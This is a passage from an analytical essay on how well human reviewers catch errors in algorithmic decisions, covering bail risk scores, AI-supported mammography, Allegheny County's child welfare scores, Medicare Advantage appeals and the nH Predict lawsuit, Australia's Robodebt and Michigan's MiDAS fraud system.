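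*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister trial in four Utah counties where judges, who decided from paper files without a hearing, were instead harsher than the score. Across 9,855 cases, judges who hadn't seen the score demanded cash from about 80% of the people whose scores favoured release, compared with about 72% for judges who had seen it. Seeing the score made judges somewhat more lenient, but these counts can't establish whether the extra releases were good decisions.

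In both trials the same judges worked with and without the score, which could bias the results if judges learn from it. In Green and Chen's experiment, one group made a prediction before seeing the software's answer to each case and then revised it. Even their *first* predictions were better than those of people who never saw the software, apparently because they had learned from its answers to earlier cases. If judges learned in the same way, they would decide better even in hearings without the score, and the trials would understate the score's effect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore classifies trials by whether researchers randomised single decisions, decision-makers or whole groups of them, and by whether they looked for effects that build up with exposure. Laboratory sessions of 12 or 40 cases are too short to show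 whether reviewers get bored after a thousand.

### Radiologists and breast screening

The most impressive result for people working with software comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software ranked the images by risk and marked suspicious areas, and most images then went to one radiologist. Radiologists with the software found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the pairs without it, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, the software had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

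The other cancers appeared between screenings. These were 12% less common with the software, but the difference could be due to chance. The percentages imply that for every 100 cancers in the ordinary group, screening found about 74 and 26 appeared later, while a group of the same size screened with the software would have about 95 and 23. So the software helped find about 21 more cancers, but only about 3 fewer appeared between screenings. A later screening would presumably have found many of the other 18 or so in time, and a few might never have done any harm. This is still a good result, and it took much less work.

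The trial shows that one radiologist with software can replace two without it. But because it didn't include software working alone, it doesn't show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologist corrected, or whether she added any of her own.

Two differences suggest that people and software will work together better on mammograms than on bail decisions. A radiologist can examine a spot the software marks, but a judge who sees that a defendant scores five out of six for risk of missing court has nothing comparable to examine, because the court date is still in the future. Radiologists are also highly trained in this task, so they are more like the people classifying birds than those guessing at hotel reviews.

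Radiologists who read mammograms can also find out when they were wrong. A woman they recall gets further tests, and a cancer they missed often becomes apparent before the next screening. By contrast, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their choices had been right, and recruiters seldom hear what became of the applicants they rejected. Finally, a suspicious mammogram leads to another test, so a false alarm causes a woman some days of worry, whereas a refusal of bail or a job takes effect immediately.

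Even trained people reviewing medical images sometimes accept wrong answers from AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a trial by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. Automation bias, in which a person goes along with a machine's wrong answer, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. That is a share of the errors, not of the scans, so the clinicians may have been more accurate overall with AI than without it.

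### Raising the catch rate

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer is the best-supported improvement in these experiments, though a modest one. Green and Chen scored each version on a scale where unaided people were at 0 and the software was at 1. When judging defendants, participants who just saw the software's prediction scored 0.46, and those who gave their own answer first scored 0.60. For loans, the scores were 0.68 and 0.82. Deciding first also cut the racial gap in how far the software pushed risk estimates upwards, from 0.38 to 0.07. However, the person has to do the whole job before consulting the machine, so an office loses most of the time it hoped to save.

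Explanations produced no general improvement in Green and Chen's experiment, although participants who were given explanations when judging loans did rely more on the software when it was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found that on average neither explanations nor a statement of the AI's confidence made a difference. These findings apply only to reviewers, and claimants may still need an explanation to know what to contest.

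Green and Chen told some participants the actual outcome after each case, and those participants did worse than people who used the same software without feedback. Each borrower had either defaulted or repaid, so the participants who saw outcomes began predicting 0% or 100% far more often. Feedback on a reviewer's record over many cases might avoid this, but the experiment didn't test it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may increase people's reliance on a machine, and that having to answer to others reduces automation bias. If so, an approver who has five seconds per file and whose manager counts only files per hour is poorly placed to catch an error. Requiring her to give written reasons to someone who reads them would probably help more than showing her another screen of explanation. The office could also use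 her reasons to check whether she overrides the machine more often for some groups than for others, a concern raised by the Dutch and European experiments.

An office can measure the catch rate, *d*, by planting refusals it knows to be wrong among the files, and can measure *f* by planting refusals it knows to be right. Planting wrong refusals may also keep reviewers alert, though none of the experiments described here tested whether it improves their performance. Most organisations that advertise a human in the loop could measure *d* and *f* within a few weeks.

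### Reconsidering a contested case

Gaudeul and colleagues distinguish between checking an AI's suggestions before anyone acts on them and reviewing its decisions when someone appeals. Their experiment, like the others described here, tested only the checking. No reviewer in these experiments received a letter from the person refused.

That letter could matter more than anything the researchers varied. Catherine Taylor, for example, could have told a reviewer that the background check had used somebody else's record. A reviewer with such a letter has knowledge the software lacks, as the people classifying birds did, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that the reviewer and software together should then do better than the software alone. A borrower who writes only that he is sure he would repay gives the reviewer much less information. She must then second-guess the software's prediction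 from roughly the same facts, and people doing that have repeatedly made the results of good software worse.

Some people who were rightly refused will also send persuasive letters, so a reviewer's false override rate could rise along with her catch rate. Selective adherence is also a danger, because an official who finds a refusal unsurprising for a claimant of a certain background may read that claimant's evidence less carefully. On appeal, it is also hard to have the reviewer decide before she learns the software's decision. Even if the office hides the software's score, she knows the claimant was refused, because only people who were refused have reason to appeal.

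An agency could test this with files it already holds. It would select a few hundred contested refusals for which it has since established the right answer, and remove the outcome of the original review. It would randomly assign reviewers to get either the file alone or the file with the claimant's letter and documents, and show half of each group the software's score. The agency could then calculate each group's catch rate and false override rate, separately for refusals based on false records, on misapplied rules and on predictions.

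## Records of overrides and appeals

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving the staff of its child welfare hotline a computer-generated risk score for most of the calls they took. A fault in the system made some of the scores wrong. Deliberately giving staff wrong scores on calls about real children would have been unethical, but the county was open about the fault, and researchers could examine how the staff had responded.

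### Overrides before a decision takes effect

Staff at a county child welfare hotline decide which calls warrant an investigation. A score from 1 to 20 reflects the chance that the county will later remove a child from home or receive another call about the family. When the estimated risk of removal scores 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case. A fault made the database return zeros for some facts about a family's history. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

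Staff overrode the system, by not investigating, on 34% of the calls it flagged at 18 or above and 43% of those it flagged by mistake, which is not a large difference. They did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the staff's extra suspicion was mostly well founded.

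The staff had heard the caller and could open the county's records, which still showed the family's correct history. They had also learned the job before the score existed. They may never have noticed that a particular score was wrong, but a worker who judged each call by what she heard and read would still disagree with the score most often when the fault kept the score from reflecting the facts.

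The "correct" score is what the software would have predicted with the right inputs, and it leaves out things the staff should consider, such as an investigation that finished last month. Staff can therefore be right to override a correctly calculated flag, so these percentages only roughly estimate a catch rate and a false override rate.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a US city where judges could override an algorithm's recommendation about whom to release before trial. When they did so, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The paper offers suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

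The weaker judges sat in the same courts and presumably could have learned many of the same things. Extra information helps only reviewers who can tell which parts of it are predictive, which fits the older finding that interviews made clinicians' predictions relatively worse. A court that let only its best tenth of judges override the score would probably make fewer errors, but it would need outcomes from a great many cases to identify those judges.

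Judges sometimes override risk scores for reasons unrelated to prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) evaluated the use of risk scores in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also departed systematically from the recommendations, and Stevenson and Doleac detected neither a gain in public safety nor a fall in imprisonment. The 2019 version, which concerns Virginia, reports that judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame, even though youth raises a defendant's predicted risk.

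These judges had a second aim, rather than knowledge about risk that the tool had missed. A researcher who scored each act of leniency as a failed prediction would therefore exaggerate how badly they predict. The same doubt applies less strongly to the 90% of bail judges, because the law usually gives bail judges fewer aims to balance than it gives sentencing judges.

### Appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers

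Allegheny's staff could correct a score before it affected a family, whereas patients appeal only after a refusal. One of the fullest records of such appeals comes from American health insurance. Medicare is the US public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. In 2024, about 33 million people were in Medicare Advantage, the part of the programme in which private insurers provide the cover. For expensive care, such as a hospital stay or chemotherapy, the insurer usually has to agree in advance to pay, a step known as prior authorization.

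The health research organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. The figures don't separate decisions that involved software from those that did not.

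Multiplying 11.5% by 80.7% gives 9.3%, the share of all refusals that appeals corrected. In round numbers, there were 470,000 appeals, of which 380,000 succeeded and 90,000 failed, and another 3.6 million refusals that nobody contested. If the insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong depends almost entirely on those 3.6 million:

| Share of uncontested refusals that were wrong | Share of all refusals that were wrong |
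|---|---|
| None | 9.3% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 80.7%, as among appeals | 80.7% |
| All | 98% |

The appeal figures are consistent with every row. Wrongful refusals could make up anywhere from about 0.7% to 7.5% of all 52.8 million decisions. The records contain nothing about wrongful approvals, because no patient would appeal them.

Even the 9.3% depends on the standard used to judge a refusal. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the first request lacked a document. In such a case, the refusal was wrong by a medical standard because the patient needed the care, but the insurer may have decided correctly on the documents it had. Appeals may therefore work mainly by supplying missing evidence.

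KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. This is not good evidence that the reversal rate has fallen from 80.7%, because the newer figures cover only six insurers and leave out appeals over urgent requests. They also can't update the 9.3% appeal rate, since insurers don't have to publish how many refusals people appealed.

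Refusal rates can mislead for a similar reason. In 2024 UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, refused 12.8% of requests, while Elevance refused 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and Elevance received 3.0, so each refused about 13 requests for every 100 members. An insurer can lower its refusal rate by requiring permission for routine treatments that it always approves.

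KFF also compares Medicare Advantage with other insurance. In 2025, insurers reversed 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal marketplace. The rate in Medicare Advantage may be higher partly because appeals rejected by the insurer go automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at their own refusals. If so, the first reviewer's performance depends partly on who will check the decision, much as having to answer to others reduced automation bias in experiments. But insurers might also be giving in to avoid trouble, which would produce the same reversal rate.

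### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Reversal rates are highest for refused admissions to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the HHS inspector general, covers 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests for admission. Patients and their doctors or hospitals appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of the time. naviHealth, a contractor that UnitedHealth owns, handled half of all the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed. Becker's reports that the figure for UnitedHealth's own plans was 99.7% (*Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*).

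A company that reverses its refusals in 997 of 1,000 appeals is either refusing people it should approve or approving anyone who complains. Either way, its first decisions are a very poor guide to who qualifies.

naviHealth also runs nH Predict, software that compares a patient with a database of six million others and predicts how much care the patient will need. In November 2023 the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. One was Gene Lokken, aged 91, who had broken his leg and ankle. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter critical of the industry, the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His family did appeal, without success.

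The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew its model had "a 90% error rate" but used it anyway because it knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. The 90% is the rate at which denials were reversed on appeal. Medical Economics' *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* reports that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, either inside the company or before federal administrative judges.

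On the complaint's two figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Nobody would know whether the other 99,800 refusals were wrongful, so the wrongful share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%. The plaintiffs' inference would hold only if the few people who appealed resembled everyone who didn't.

A successful appeal also doesn't directly measure the accuracy of nH Predict, which predicts a length of stay. Testing it would require comparing its predictions with how long patients really needed care. The records can't easily show that, because a patient whose cover stops on day 19 may go home on day 20 whether or not she is ready. The inspector general's 97% figure doesn't show whether the predictions were accurate either, because it concerns requests for admission, whereas the families complain that the company cut off care already under way.

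UnitedHealth denies that the software decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists by the company's description, can approve care but cannot refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, known as medical directors, who review each patient's records against Medicare's rules.

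If that is accurate, nH Predict is decision support. But the software could affect who gets refused by influencing which cases the coordinators pass on. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. That target gives a coordinator a reason to refer a patient who stays longer than predicted, even though she can't refuse him herself. How much the doctors correct depends on how long they spend on each case and how often they disagree, and the company's description gives neither figure.

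The court has not decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the claims but let two contract claims go ahead, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reported. He allowed those two because UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining dispute is whether the company broke a promise that people would decide, so the families could win even if nH Predict were very accurate.

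*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it, but let the company withhold the source code and data. The order also cites a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. That finding is a good reason to demand the documents, but because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase isn't evidence of which one caused it.

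naviHealth's other work suggests that the software is not the whole explanation. Becker's reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, where, on the company's evidence to the court, it doesn't use nH Predict. For skilled nursing it refused 14%. Across all the insurers, appeals succeeded in only 36% of the hospital cases and 43% of the rehabilitation cases, according to AHA, the American Hospital Association.

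The case has moved slowly and is still at an early stage. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group again denied the allegations and said that the case was unsuitable for a class action. In the May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. At a hearing in September, she extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the others.

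### Reversals of human decisions

Decisions made by people are also often reversed on appeal, which makes reversal rates this high less damning for software. In Britain, officials decide claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, after a health professional has assessed the claimant. According to the Ministry of Justice, claimants in recent years have won around two-thirds of the appeals that reached a tribunal hearing. Fewer than one in ten of the original decisions reach a hearing.

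Claimants must first ask the department to reconsider, so the tribunal never hears from those who succeed or give up at that stage. The tribunal also hears the claimant in person, whereas the original official usually did not. It can reverse a refusal because a woman describes how long it takes her to get dressed, even when nothing suggests the official misread her file. As with the missing medical documents, the new evidence may matter more than having a second person decide.

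Social media companies make far more decisions, and software makes many of them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users challenge post removals and account suspensions, and the European Commission has reported that platforms reversed roughly 30% of challenged decisions. A user can contest a deleted post in less than a minute, so people with weak cases lose little by trying, while a disability appeal can take months. The difference in reversal rates therefore doesn't show that moderation software is more accurate than British benefits officials.

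The Act fixes one defect of the Medicare figures by letting a person who reported a post challenge a decision to leave it up. Reviewers can therefore see both wrongful removals and wrongful approvals. A benefits office has no equivalent, since no third party has a stake in a single overpaid claim.

### Who appeals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorization for only a few services. KFF's figures for 2022 show how much appeals differed by service. The last column is the product of the first two.

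| Service | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Some hospital outpatient treatment | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Some medical equipment, such as power wheelchairs | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Appeals over equipment succeeded most often but corrected the smallest share of refusals, because 98.5% of the people who needed wheelchairs never appealed. An official who looked only at the success rate might wrongly think that the appeal system worked best for them.

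The pattern would make sense if people appeal only when they are confident of winning. An ambulance company that takes the same patient to dialysis every week has a steady income at stake, and probably a billing office that routinely files appeals, including weak ones. Someone who needs one wheelchair has no such office, so perhaps only the clearest cases are appealed. We can't confirm this from the table, because equipment refusals may have been wrong more often than ambulance refusals.

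Few appeals can mean that people are discouraged from appealing or that they have little to complain about. In 2024, members of Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans appealed only 1.6% of refusals, the lowest share of any large insurer, and 51% of their appeals succeeded, also the lowest. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated group of doctors, so its doctors may settle many disagreements with the insurer before there is anything to appeal.

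In the invented benefits office, people the office wrongly refused were 15 times as likely to ask for review as people it rightly refused. These records can't show whether the difference is anywhere near that large among real people. They also can't test Huq's conjecture that richer families appeal more, because insurers report only totals for each contract, without details about the patients. KFF describes appeals as complicated and time-consuming, which must be hardest on people who are ill or alone. Someone who has just left hospital has only days before the refusal harms her. Her family may pay for the care, or she may go home without it, and in the data both cases look the same as a patient who agreed with the insurer.

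The inspector general also found that insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. There may be sound reasons for the gap, since nursing home residents already receive some care. But if these residents are also less able to appeal, a reversal rate would give the least weight to the insurers' worst mistakes.

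### Checking the refusals that nobody contested

Reviewing a random sample of uncontested refusals would narrow the range of 9% to 98%. Suppose doctors re-examined 1,000 of the 3.6 million and found 200 wrong. The true share of wrong refusals would then probably lie between 17.5% and 22.5% among uncontested refusals, and between about 25% and 29% among all refusals. A thousand reviews would add little to the 470,000 appeals that insurers handled that year.

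In 2022 the inspector general reported on a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Doctors who reviewed the files found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, by KFF's count, insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed. Using the reversal rate as an error rate would have overstated the problem about sixfold.

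This is the best evidence available that people with strong cases are much more likely to appeal, though the two figures use different standards. Insurers may reverse a refusal after receiving new documents, while the doctors asked whether the original request should have been approved. The sample of 250 cases has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way. It is also old and predates UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, which began that July, so it provides no estimate for the disputed tool.

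If the 13% rate had applied to the 4.1 million refusals of 2024, more than 500,000 of them would have been wrong.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and a random check has to allow for them. If reviewers correctly identify 80% of wrongful refusals, mistakenly object to 10% of sound ones, and object to 20% of the sample overall, the real error rate is (20 − 10)/(80 − 10), or about 14%. An agency could estimate the reviewers' two rates by planting files whose correct outcomes are known. It should also hide which cases people appealed, so that reviewers apply the same standard to every case, and let reviewers phone the patient or the doctor to catch false facts in the file.

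The sample would help some people directly, because the agency could reverse each wrongful refusal it found. The agency could also sample approvals to estimate how many were wrong, and compare nursing home residents with other patients, or cases that involved nH Predict with cases that didn't. The inspector general has asked Medicare's administrators to collect data on each request, including the service and the contractor. Those data would show where refusals cluster, but someone would still have to read the case files to learn which refusals were wrong.

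## Inquiries into failed public systems

Michigan's unemployment agency did not review fraud findings that nobody had appealed until after a scandal, when it reopened more than 62,000 of them and reversed most. Australia and the Netherlands have also had to undo large numbers of decisions against benefit claimants. The inquiries and lawsuits that followed showed what officials had known and which checks they had removed.

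### Income averaging in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, which they reported at the time. Employers gave the tax office only a total for the year or part of it. The department's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights it covered, a method called *income averaging*, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

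Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, reports no earnings and correctly receives benefit. If her employer reports the whole financial year as her period of employment, the software divides A$26,000 by 26 and credits her with A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she was on benefit. She now appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings, and the department demands money back.

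Averaging income gives the right answer for people with steady wages. The judge who approved the first settlement with victims wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021) that ministers and senior officials should have seen that many claimants have casual or intermittent work. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the data for the later inquiry, had spotted the problem in 2017. His reaction at the time was "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

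The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but had only treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year, staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. An officer read each file, contacted the claimant and, if that didn't settle the matter, made the employer supply details. Under Robodebt, the mismatch became the evidence, and the claimant had to disprove it. This account comes from the overview of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the overview.

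Disproving the debt was hard. The letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department had told claimants on its own website to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In trials in 2015 only about 40% of people made contact, and the department treated silence as grounds for a debt, to which it could add a 10% penalty. Some people who did reply confirmed the correct total for the year, as instructed, and still got a debt because the software then averaged that figure. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

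The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Some of these people did owe money. When the department recalculated some of the debts from payslips, it found that the claimants owed as much as it had taken, or more. Every debt that rested on averaging alone was still legally wrong, but the error rate was lower when measured by who had actually been overpaid. How much lower can't be worked out from the total of 433,000.

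### Warnings, appeals and an audit

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 two ministers received a briefing stating that the plan would need new legislation. By March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. It left out the word "averaging" and claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission found, in a passage that Beach quotes, that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal position had reversed.

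Claimants had a right of human review by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members were independent of the department and could set a debt aside. Murphy counted about 29 rulings against averaging by the end of May 2017. In the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister later cited a total of 424 from the Royal Commission's report. Another 114 rulings accepted averaging, though The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Commission's view that these were made without considering the relevant law. Tribunal members therefore rejected averaging in roughly four out of five of these cases, which is a high rate of error detection for a reviewer.

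A claimant's win at the tribunal made almost no difference to anyone else. There was about one ruling against the department for every thousand people with an unlawful debt. After each loss, the department did what the tribunal ordered for that claimant, usually by getting better evidence of their income, and kept averaging everyone else's. It could have appealed to a higher tier if it thought the tribunal was wrong, but it didn't. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier rulings, so the next claimant had no way of knowing that the last one had won.

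The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Commission that she had not read a key ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported her saying that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions a year for each member of staff. Staff had other work, but someone needed to read only a few of the rulings on averaging to see that they all made the same point.

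Robodebt also had the kind of audit that Huq and Coglianese would rather rely on. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, examined the whole system in early 2017. In April he reported that its rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements", and ministers quoted this to their critics for the next two years. Officials had sent him a recent legal opinion in favour of averaging. When he pressed them for earlier advice, they produced the 2014 warning and a false explanation of why it no longer applied.

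In the first half of 2017, tribunal members reviewing individual files got the law right, while the Ombudsman, reviewing the whole system, got it wrong. The most likely reason is that a tribunal member needed only the claimant's evidence and the text of the Act, whereas the Ombudsman relied on the department to explain its own legal position. An auditor with stronger powers to demand documents might have done better, but the case is still evidence against the view that audits make individual appeals unnecessary.

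The scheme continued after another warning in August 2018, when an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version. Two individual claims in the Federal Court ended Robodebt. In the first, the department recalculated Ms Masterton's debt as zero, hoping that she would then drop her case. This is the easiest way to defeat a right of review, because the claimant gets the right result but the rule stays in place. Ms Amato brought the second claim. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaged data could not prove a debt without other evidence, and in November the government accepted a court declaration to that effect in her case.

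Citron argued that one claimant's challenge can expose a fault affecting thousands, but that the others benefit only if somebody makes the agency correct it for all of them. The tribunal's rulings had exposed the fault by March 2017 at the latest, but nobody made the department act on them for more than two and a half years.

### Refunds and misconduct findings in Australia

In 2020 the government cancelled the unpaid debts and began to refund what it had collected. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone affected, brought another A$112 million in 2021. Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". He saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known it was unlawful, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

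The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used them to challenge the 2021 settlement, alleging that officials either knew the scheme was unlawful or recklessly ignored the possibility. The government settled again before the allegation went to trial, and in June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

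The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the average payment will be at most about A$3,500 after the litigation funder takes its A$35 million. Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending mainly on whether the government collected money from them, or ask for an individual assessment. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out by March 2027 and the assessed ones to begin in mid-2028. Some claimants received their first letters in 2016. The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion from the package of measures that included Robodebt, and The New Daily puts the cost of the failure at more than A$2.4 billion.

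Individual officials have been held to account for less. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings on 11 March 2026 (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The NACC found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials of the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because some of the key admissions are not admissible in a criminal court.

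Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports that in 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 of the 16 people who went before it had broken the public service's code of conduct.

Robodebt's software did exactly what its designers intended, and government lawyers had described the flaw before the system began operating. The case therefore does not fit the idea of a responsibility gap, in which nobody could have foreseen what a machine would do. It took a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence to establish who had ignored the lawyers' advice.

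### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system could find unemployed people guilty of fraud without any staff member reviewing the case. It also checked claims from as early as 2007, according to Government Technology. People had 30 days to contest a finding, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed sum from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan Public (2016) reports that, according to the state auditor, many never received a notice. The agency's revenue from fraud penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million, according to Psyche, which for a while made the errors look like success.

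The published error rates for MiDAS vary because they come from different batches of cases, which the agency itself re-examined.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch decided by software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| All cases decided by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases started by software and passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) and the other two from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the first batch is part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the software's other findings. The well-known 93% is therefore too high for the whole system, and 85% is the better figure to quote.

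Both figures are also about fraud, which requires intent. The agency says that in most of the cases it reversed, people had received money they weren't due but had not meant to cheat. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), found that only 5% of reversals involved no overpayment. The software was apparently much better at finding overpayments than at deciding who was dishonest, and there is no reason to expect a table of wages to show whether someone meant to cheat.

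Some of the remaining errors resembled those made in Australia. Employers had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that people had not earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefit.

The 44% error rate is the most interesting figure because it comes from cases in which a person was involved. Huq compared it to flipping a coin. But the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out everyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose investigators received 100 flagged cases with the same mix as the software's own findings, 85 wrong and 15 right, and upheld all 15 correct ones. If 44% of the findings they upheld were wrong, they would have let through about 12 false accusations and stopped the other 73, or about 86% of them.

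The true mix was probably different, and the agency may have been slower to reverse its investigators' decisions than its software's. Still, the calculation shows that a check can be very useful even when a large share of the accusations that survive it are wrong. Measuring properly what share of false accusations the investigators caught would require the number of people they cleared, which Michigan's figures don't include.

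The agency's review also provides rare evidence of how often uncontested decisions are wrong. Only about 7% of the fraud findings from this period had been appealed, and according to the state auditor, just 8% of appealed findings were upheld. The agency reversed about 70% of the 62,784 findings that nobody appealed. Failing to appeal was weak evidence in Michigan that the accusation was true, presumably because so many people had not heard about it until the state took their money. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, people with strong cases seemed much more likely to appeal than others.

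When Michigan's unemployment agency finished its review in August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million. It had already stopped letting the software decide alone, and its director had moved to "special projects", according to Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017). Michelle Beebe, the agency's new head, said she wanted to fix problems rather than place blame.

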